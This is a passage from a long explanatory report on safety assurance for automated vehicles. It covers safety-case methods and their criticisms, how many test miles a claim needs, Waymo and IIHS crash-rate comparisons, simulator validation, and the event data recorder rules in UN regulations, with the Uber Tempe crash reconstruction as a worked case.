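Another difficulty is that several companies may each hold part of the evidence. A carmaker may buy its driving software from a supplier and sell the finished vehicle to a taxi operator. In October the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency set out how an authority might approve the automated driving system (ADS) separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would mean assessors don't have to repeat work for every vehicle type, but a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

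HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), a British proposal from an engineering consultancy, would have the manufacturer report on the system and the operator report on its deployment. The regulator would read these reports instead of the full safety cases, which may be impractical to scrutinise. This is a sensible way to save time, but a summary of the crossing branch could easily leave out the 120 recordings on which the reviewers disagreed. A regulator who works from summaries therefore needs the right to open any branch, and should occasionally do so without warning.

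### When a claim fails

Suppose the taxi in service detects pedestrians late in 4 of 10,000 encounters instead of 2. The four allowances then add up to 11, above the limit of 10. The taxi may still yield often enough, because the other parts may fail less often than their allowances assume, but the argument no longer supports the claim. The company can improve the detector, lower the taxi's speed, remove the difficult crossings from the ODD, or gather evidence that the other parts do fail less often. It should not raise the limit after seeing the result unless it can justify the new limit independently.

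Under type approval, the authority can refuse approval while the gap remains, or withdraw it after granting it. The Alliance complained that the draft contained no timetable from submission to decision, no process for resolving disagreements and no appeal. The complaint is fair, because competent reviewers can disagree about an argument.

### Safety cases for learned systems

The crossing branch works only if engineers can test the map, the pedestrian detector and the planner separately. With an end-to-end system, the company has to test whether the taxi as a whole yields. Showing that it meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, fewer than in any row of the table. But passing those tests would not show how the taxi recognised the pedestrians, so the company would have less reason to expect it to yield at crossings unlike the ones tested.

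Lee and colleagues describe the wider problem for trained AI. Developers find out what a model can do after training it, rather than specifying this beforehand. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, as with the pedestrian's intention. The model may also belong to another company, which can change it in ways the user doesn't control.

This last point affects supply-chain agents more than cars. A firm whose buying agent runs on another company's language model may have a careful safety case for a version that is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, so the method can extend to purchasing. Developers of systems like this often argue that the software is no worse than the existing process, which is a weak argument if nobody measured how well that process worked.

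Two recent papers apply safety cases to learned driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety-case writers using this method must deliberately look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Every step in the argument must also be of a recognised kind, such as making a claim more specific, dividing it into parts or supporting it with a calculation.

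Six of the seven authors work at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve, the British developer of the end-to-end driving system AV2.0. They divided the safety case into three parts, covering requirements, testing and the period after launch, and then into fifteen stages of work. For each stage they examined the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational setting, and how to measure the quality of each. A complete case would contain at least 150 sub-cases, so they designed fifteen spreadsheets to hold it.

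The paper fills in three of the fifteen spreadsheets for AV2.0. In the spreadsheet on the people who test the system, the evidence is their CVs, and the check on that evidence is a report that each person is suitably qualified. The spreadsheet on methods after launch lists documented procedures and audit reports. None of the entries is a driving result, so they would look the same even if a highly qualified team carried out every test properly and found that AV2.0 fails to yield at crossings. The spreadsheets also have no column for defeaters, the main thing that Assurance 2.0 adds to older methods.

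Near the top of the case, Chen and colleagues replace "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", and they support the step with a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end system, that side claim is among the hardest to establish, because nobody can write down everything a driver has to do. Chen and colleagues do show how to organize a very large case so that a reviewer can trace a claim to the document meant to support it. They acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are not enough to judge complex evidence.

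*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into driving actions. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that also comments on its own driving. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while a child is standing behind it, and ordinary safety cases for automated vehicles do not address this hazard.

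The paper lists nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and identifies what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. It also lists safe instructions and their expected results, which a normal hazard analysis leaves out. It then builds two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second pattern is useful because a car that refused every instruction would still satisfy the first claim. The patterns also make the role of context explicit, since an instruction to reverse may be safe in an empty car park and lethal at a school gate.

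The case covers SimLingo only in the CARLA driving simulator, and the paper's text does not report how often the model rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones. One reason the paper gives for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which matter in a simulator benchmark but not to a passenger. Under the procedure for building the case, the analyst searches the system's documents for suitable support for each lowest-level claim. The procedure includes a step for refining the case, but no step requires anyone to look for evidence against a claim.

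### What developers publish

Companies that run driverless vehicles publish much less than a complete safety case. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, published its framework in 2021 as a tree of claims supporting the top claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Waymo's paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how the company decides that the remaining risk is reasonable. Outsiders can use such documents to check whether a company has forgotten a whole class of hazard, but not whether a particular claim is true, because the company does not publish the evidence.

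Researchers have gone further with SMIRK, a much smaller, experimental emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), and outsiders can inspect both the software and the argument. But SMIRK operates in a simulator, has a deliberately narrow ODD, and involves no commercial secrets.

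An outside audit can partly make up for this secrecy if the auditor sees the evidence and publishes the scope of the work. A certificate for a company's remote-assistance procedures, for instance, would not cover the crossing branch. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know which claims the auditor tested, who chose them, and whether the auditor could see raw recordings.

### The Nimrod criticism

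The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near hot pipes. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for decades. BAE Systems, the main contractor, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

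Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the method encourages this kind of mistake. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that does not, a tendency called confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show how the system could cause harm, and use what they find to change the design. Chen and colleagues, citing her 2020 white paper, add that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

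Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the practice, under the name "risk case", and asked for shorter documents that the operators wrote themselves. These changes address the complaint about paperwork better than the one about bias, because a short document can be as one-sided as a long one.

Assurance 2.0 is a more direct reply, since it requires the people writing a safety case to look for defeaters, or reasons why they might be wrong. This works only if they look hard, and a team under pressure to launch might list only the doubts it knows how to answer. The company could ask people outside the project to find defeaters, and reward them for finding good ones.

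Software that generates safety cases could make the paperwork problem worse. Researchers cited by Yu and colleagues have used language models to draft arguments and to look for defeaters. Looking for defeaters seems more valuable, because a false doubt mostly wastes a reviewer's time, while a fluent false argument may persuade the reviewer. Auditors also can no longer treat a case's length as a sign that somebody thought about it.

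### The objection from American carmakers

The Alliance supports safety cases in principle, and told NHTSA that they should be the meaningful proof of safety. But it objects to making them, and the SMS, part of the federal safety standards, which must set objective requirements for the vehicle itself. An SMS concerns how a company works, so it sets no minimum level of safety, and the result of an audit depends partly on who carries it out.

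The association also argues that assessing a safety case before launch amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff. It would prefer a separate documentation regulation that lets officials review or audit a safety case as they do other required records, without approving it before launch. It adds that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases to the depth envisaged in the UN text.

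The legal argument is strong, because a requirement to write a good safety case does not fit a law that demands objective performance standards. The argument that process rules set no minimum level of safety is weaker in practice. The Alliance's own letter quotes NHTSA acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics for automated driving performance standards do not yet exist. Until they do, rejecting process rules would leave no binding rules in their place.

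American litigation creates another problem related to Leveson's criticism. The Alliance warns that lawyers could obtain safety cases and internal analyses in a lawsuit and use them as admissions. An engineer who writes that the evidence about pedestrians' intentions is weak may be giving the other side strong evidence, so the company has a reason to discourage such notes. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. There are good reasons to protect candid doubts, but blanket protection would also hide from injured people that a company knew about a danger and did nothing.

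## Gathering evidence from simulation, test tracks and road miles

Every branch of a safety case ends in evidence. Developers gather most of it by running the driving software in simulation, driving the vehicle on a closed track, and driving it on public roads.

A simulator can send the taxi past the parked van 10,000 times in a night, with the pedestrian stepping out a little earlier or later each time. It can also safely test what happens when the pedestrian steps out too late for the taxi to avoid them. But simulated pedestrians do only what the simulator's model allows, and simulated camera images leave out some of the glare, dirt and odd clothing of a real street.

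A track test uses real brakes, tyres and sensors, with a dummy pulled out from behind a real van. Engineers can repeat it almost exactly while an official watches. But they might manage only a few dozen runs a day, and they can test only situations that somebody thought of beforehand.

In tests on public roads, vehicles encounter real behavior from other people, so testers don't have to guess it. Dangerous situations are rare, but someone may get hurt in them. Only road driving yields an actual crash rate, and measuring one takes a great many miles.

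### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a vehicle has the same small chance F of some event, such as a fatal crash, in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without the event is (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a clean run of n miles would be surprising for such a vehicle, so engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. For a confidence level C, they set (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and take logarithms, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

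miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / event rate

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is 2.996. This is where the 3/n rule in the pedestrian-crossing example came from.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, applied the rule to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

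Crashes in which an airbag deploys are far more common. According to Waymo, human-driven cars in the areas where it runs driverless taxis are involved in 1.61 such crashes per million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 0.00000161 gives 1.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in a month. A company can therefore support a claim about airbag crashes or injuries years before it can support one about deaths. It cannot safely infer the claim about deaths from the others, because an automated vehicle might have very few minor crashes and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a pedestrian while travelling at full speed.

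A clean run shows only that a vehicle is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20% lower than the benchmark, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, it would need 77 million miles to show a 20% lower rate of crashes that deploy an airbag.

They concluded that developers cannot prove safety before launch by test driving alone, and this still holds even with much larger fleets. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total without a human driver at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Waymo drove the additional 100 million or so miles in six months, but as a commercial service, after launch. Even at that pace,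 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to make a separate claim about deaths, which it counts under "serious injury or worse".

### Why an update weakens old miles

The mileage rule assumes that the chance of a crash is the same for every mile. A software update may change that chance, and the miles driven before it are evidence about the old software. Engineers can argue that the old evidence about pedestrians still holds after an update to the parking routine, but that argument depends on how the software works and is harder to make for an end-to-end system.

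Pooling the miles of many releases can hide a bad one. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.29 airbag crashes per million, and a new release then drives 10 million miles at about five times that rate, 1.5 per million. The pooled rate rises only to 0.34, still 79% below the human benchmark. An analyst who looked at the new release alone would see about 15 crashes instead of the three expected at the earlier rate, and would raise the alarm. This check is hardly possible for deaths, because at Waymo's recent pace a release would have to go 16 months without a change or a death to reach 275 million miles.

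Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles. It points out that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data weakens the statistics, and that studies of automatic emergency braking pool several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far. For each new release, the company relies on its internal tests and safety case.

Miles already driven also become weaker evidence when a fleet moves to a new city or type of road. Insurers partly address this with credibility weighting, which relies more on a wider benchmark while a fleet's own record is small and gives that record more weight as it grows. The 2026 pricing paper applies this method to self-driving fleets whose ODD changes.

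Near misses can also provide evidence sooner because they are more common than crashes. In October, the European Commission presented research on near-miss indicators to the UN working group, using American recordings of everyday driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But the drivers in the recordings were human, and following distance could miss faults in an automated taxi, such as a failure to recognise prams.

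### Building a human benchmark

To say that a fleet crashes less than people do, researchers need a human crash rate for similar driving. They usually divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove in the same area.

Waymo compares its taxis with human-driven passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. It weights the parts of each city by how much its taxis drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark for crashes with any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead in both cities. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the weighting does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

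A self-driving fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it has to be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Using the first rate would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

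Drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. American government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true number is about 1.47 times the police count. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Nobody has a good estimate for unreported airbag crashes, so Waymo leaves that benchmark uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

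The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, dealt with under-reporting by removing the automated vehicles' minor bumps instead of adjusting the human police records. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, and two with incomplete descriptions. They read the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have called the police in 22% of them.

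### What the fleet studies found

Waymo's own researchers published the first large comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. By January 2025 the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, enough to compare eleven types of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues reported 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse.

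The newest figures from Waymo use the same method and run to June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. A fleet with a true average of nearly nine such crashes could, with some luck, have only three, so the real reduction might be closer to 85%. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and lists the case as unknown until it has one.

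Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. The share is high mainly because other types of crash have almost disappeared. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is still 48% lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The software controls only its own following distance, though it makes being hit from behind more likely if it brakes hard for a shadow.

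The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. It compared third-party liability claims, in which someone else seeks compensation, against Waymo's taxis with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over 3.8 million miles, the taxis had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to the pricing paper. Claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police, and they come closer than crash counts to showing who was responsible. However, outsiders cannot check them as easily because insurers do not publish the records.

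The IIHS study is the most useful check on this evidence because its researchers do not work for Waymo. They found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers had 900,509 such crashes in about 222 billion miles, as Collision Repair Mag reported, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo reported.

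According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. The Austin result means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and average human drivers would have had two or three such crashes over that distance. The smaller reduction in San Francisco deserves more attention. IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, which probably includes quieter streets than the ones where most taxi passengers travel, and so makes the human drivers look better. Waymo weights its own benchmark towards the streets it uses.

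None of these results carries over to another company's vehicles or to self-driving technology as a whole. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared several groups in San Francisco, including human Uber drivers and the driverless cars of Waymo and its former rival Cruise. Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though the study had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise.

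Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other operators, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report. This can reveal an unusual pattern, but it doesn't measure how often vehicles crash. Judged by its mix of crashes, Waymo would look bad at front-to-rear collisions, although it has about half as many as human drivers do.

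### Disputes over the comparison

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which is a common objection to it. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A rough calculation suggests that excluding impaired and distracted drivers would not reverse the result. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in at most 53.5% of American road deaths. If excluding these drivers halved the benchmark for serious crashes, it would still be about 29, against Waymo's three. But a low average does not show that the taxi matches a competent and careful driver in each situation, which is the standard in the UN rules. For example, Waymo's taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses while its overall injury rate stayed low.

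Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, which might explain some of the difference. Swiss Re tested this by comparing them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction in property claims fell only from 88% to 86%, and the reduction in injury claims from 92% to 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Another objection is that the taxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because the airbag figure covers every vehicle in the crash.

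The comparison leaves out crashes that a vehicle causes without being touched. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, because police records do not list untouched vehicles. If a taxi stops suddenly, the car behind stops in time, and a third car hits the second, the crash would not count against the taxi, or against a human driver who did the same. This is fair only if automated taxis don't cause such crashes more often than people do, and neither set of data can show whether they do.

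A more serious problem is that the mileage data come only from Waymo, and IIHS had to use them too. Waymo does publish the case numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can repeat its analysis. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the present data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The researchers also had to use judgement when reading crash reports. For instance, if someone complained of pain but left the scene, they assumed that nobody would have called the police. The number of Waymo crashes would have to more than triple to erase the difference, so a few misjudgements would hardly affect the result. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, and they recommend better national data on crashes and mileage.

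### Driverless lorries

There is far less evidence about driverless freight. All the crash-rate comparisons with police data leave out freeways, where long-distance lorries do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, after the IIHS study period had ended.

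A crash-free early record would be only weak evidence of safety. If a lorry fleet drove a million miles with no airbag crashes, its operator could claim with 95% confidence only that the fleet's rate of such crashes was below 3 per million miles, which is almost twice the rate for human-driven cars on the streets where Waymo operates. A hundred lorries each driving 1,000 miles a day would have to go about seven and a half years without a death to show, with the same confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American average.

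That average would also be the wrong benchmark, because a loaded lorry takes longer to stop than a car and does more damage when it hits something. Researchers should compare a self-driving lorry with other heavy lorries on the same motorways. Developers often have many more miles with a human supervisor on board than without one. Those miles are useful for finding faults, but a clean record reflects both the software and the supervisor. To assess the software alone, engineers have to simulate what the lorry would have done if the supervisor had not taken over.

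### Checking a simulator against the real world

Developers cannot establish a vehicle's safety from road miles alone before launch, so they rely heavily on simulation, and someone has to check the simulator. Engineers call the full set of simulation programs a toolchain. It includes models of the vehicle, its sensors and the surrounding traffic, and the software that creates scenarios and scores the results.

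The basic way to check a simulator is to drive a manoeuvre on the track, reproduce it in simulation with the same speed, timing and road grip, and compare the results. Suppose the real taxi sometimes needs 1.5 metres more to stop from 40 km/h than the simulated one. If the simulated taxi stops one metre short of a pedestrian, the real one might hit them. The company can improve its model of the brakes, or count a simulated stop as a pass only if it leaves more than 1.5 metres to spare. It should decide how much error is acceptable before seeing the results, and test manoeuvres that it did not use to tune the model.

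Brakes are fairly easy to model, but cameras in low sun or heavy rain are much harder. Engineers can instead feed real recordings into the software, but a recording does not respond to what the software does. If the new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the images no longer match what the camera would capture. Road data help check the traffic model. If the simulator predicts three hard stops per 1,000 miles and the fleet makes nine, the simulated road users probably behave too well.

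Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the system avoids mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only software makes, because all the original crashes involved human drivers.

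Approval rules already require evidence about the toolchain. The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles includes criteria for assessing manufacturers' results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", in the words of the European Commission. The draft of Global Technical Regulation 26, the counterpart of UN Regulation 185, combined simulation, track tests and road tests. It required manufacturers to show that their simulations were credible, and some provisions covered the qualifications of individual staff working on the toolchain.

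The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports combining the three kinds of test but calls the credibility rules "extremely prescriptive". It says rules about staff qualifications do not belong in a regulation that claims to be performance-based. It also complains that the draft never defines "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer might have to keep testing without knowing when it has done enough. It thinks outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of real traffic.

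The complaint about qualifications is partly fair, because an expert can build a bad simulator. But an assessor cannot check every modelling choice from the results alone, so it makes sense to ask who made those choices. A single threshold for "sufficient" would be hard to set, because a 1.5-metre error that is harmless when the taxi stops ten metres from a pedestrian could mean a collision when it stops one metre away.

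The UN has not settled this either. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed using the approach of Regulation 185 to let simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the idea did not resolve how to define credibility levels, how to treat uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications authorities and technical services need.

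An authority could answer much of the industry's objection with a blind test. The manufacturer would state the largest error it expects and submit simulated results for a range of manoeuvres. The authority would then choose a few of those manoeuvres and repeat them on a track. If the real taxi stayed within the stated error, the authority would have less reason to ask for staff CVs.

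## Recording what the vehicle did

When a self-driving vehicle crashes in service, investigators depend mostly on the data it stored. A driverless taxi has no driver to interview, and its passengers may not have been watching the road. SAE International's recommended practice *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that the automated driving system could be "the only witness of a collision event".

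### Two recorders

Most new cars carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores physical data about a crash. It keeps a rolling record of the last few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements, and saves it when triggered. Under UN Regulation 160, which covers cars and vans, and under the American rules, the basic triggers are an airbag deployment and a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

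The text of Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex excludes location, date, time and information about the driver. It also doesn't require manufacturers to add a sensor just to supply a measurement. *UN R160* (2026), an amendment from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum for vehicle rules, adapts the regulation to vehicles that an automated driving system (ADS) can drive. It also extends the exclusion of driver information to cover "any user". An event data recorder (EDR) can show that a car slowed from 50 to 30 km/h just before impact, but it is not designed to show what the driving software had detected or decided.

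The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated driving system (ADS) was active and what it did. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the DSSAD to an aircraft's black box. Investigators can use its records to check, for instance, whether the ADS followed the right steps when it stopped the vehicle.

The UN working party on automated vehicles sees the DSSAD mainly as a tool for monitoring safety and identifying when the ADS was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party accepted that others could use the data to settle liability, but did not make this a goal. Liability will often depend on the data anyway. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is in control,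 so the time of a handover may decide whether that person faces a charge. Regulation 157, the older rule on lane keeping, allows the DSSAD's clock to be off by up to a second, although the recorder must preserve the order of events that share a time stamp.

### What Regulation 185 requires

The recorder's details are in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of Global Technical Regulation 26. Both annexes were developed from an expert group's guidance, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

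UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped events and time-series data. A time-stamped event is a single entry, such as the activation or deactivation of a driving feature, an exit from the ODD, or a fallback response when the system can't continue. Time-series data are repeated measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and information from its sensors. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that in February 2026 the expert group also agreed on definitions for detected objects.

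Time stamps are especially useful for handovers, which can begin long before a crash. In May 2026 Britain's Department for Transport showed the group a sequence from an American crash investigation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The driver received a first alert for five seconds, a second for eight, and then an instruction to put hands on the wheel. If a crash had followed immediately, a recorder that kept only the last five seconds would not have captured the first alert.

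The drafts left open whether the recorder had to store images. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction dated 16 April, made images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, and UNECE made the same change to the global text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the last edits before the June vote inserted "Mandatory" in the table in Annex 8. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists data recording among the specifications that changed in the final version. Speed, braking and detected objects may have different intervals from images, so engineers should take those from the annex.

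### A sample record

Suppose the taxi from the earlier example passes the parked van at 36 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, but this time the taxi starts braking too late, decelerating at 6 m/s². Suppose also that its software keeps a list of the objects it detects. The figures below are illustrative.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 17:31:05 | ADS activated, with no later deactivation |
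| 7.0 s before impact | Images begin; speed 36 km/h |
| 1.4 s before | Object detected 12 m ahead, type unknown |
| 1.1 s before | Same object 9 m ahead, classified as a pedestrian |
| 0.9 s before | ADS requests full braking |
| 0.8 s before | Vehicle starts to slow |
| 17:42:16 | Collision detected at 19 km/h |
| 0.9 s after impact | Vehicle stationary |
| 7.0 s after | Images end |

The ADS had been active for eleven minutes and nobody had switched it off, so it was driving. It first detected something at 12 metres and began to slow the taxi 0.6 seconds later. An engineer can calculate that the taxi would have stopped just short of the pedestrian if it had started braking a quarter of a second sooner.

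The record does not show why the software took 0.3 seconds to classify the object as a pedestrian, or why the vehicle passed the van at 36 km/h. If the images are sharp enough, they might show that a foot or the front of a pram was visible earlier. Somebody would still have to judge whether a competent and careful driver would have slowed down for the van.

### The Tempe reconstruction

The best-known reconstruction of this kind used data from a test vehicle that stored far more than the law required. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car showed the safety operator behind the wheel looking down for most of the final seconds before the crash.

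The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the software's logs to establish how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment. Its 2019 report gives this sequence. The first detection came from radar and the rest from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
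|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

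Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the information that would have shown Herzberg moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back the braking for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause hard stops. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

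A record of speed and braking would have shown only that the car slowed too late. Uber's software worked in stages and logged the output of each, so investigators could see that it had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and deliberately delayed braking. An end-to-end system may have no such stages to log.

The crash is also relevant to how many seconds a recorder should keep. SAE International recommends keeping the five seconds before the event and maintains that no facts support the idea that a longer record would change any crash analysis. In Tempe, five seconds would have preserved most of the changing classifications but missed the first radar and lidar detections, so investigators would not have known how early the system had detected something. The UN's seven seconds would have covered the whole sequence. The extra two seconds matter more on a motorway, where a car at 130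 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time.

The sampling rate also affects how precisely an investigator can reconstruct a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in March 2026 the expert group chose ten samples a second over two for the next version of the EDR rules, although industry objected to the burden. With two samples a second, an investigator may be unable to time the start of braking to better than half a second. A car braking at 6 m/s² loses 11 km/h in that time, compared with about 2 km/h in the tenth of a second between samples at the higher rate.

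### Disputes over triggers

A recorder has limited memory, so its trigger determines which seconds it keeps. The EDR's speed-change trigger works badly for pedestrians because they weigh much less than a car. If a two-tonne taxi hits a 70 kg person at 40 km/h and carries them along at its own speed, the impact slows the taxi by 40 × 70 / 2,070, or about 1.4 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² removes another 3 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total is still well below the 8 km/h threshold, so the EDR might store nothing in the sample collision.

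Regulation 160 also has a trigger for devices that protect pedestrians, such as pop-up bonnets, but many cars have no such device. For a meeting in June 2026, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed a list of triggers that includes collisions with vulnerable road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list also includes automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, bicycles and motor vehicles.

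Any collision that the ADS detects can trigger a DSSAD recording, however light the contact. But an ADS that fails to detect a cyclist may also fail to register that it has hit one. An independent contact sensor would help catch such collisions.

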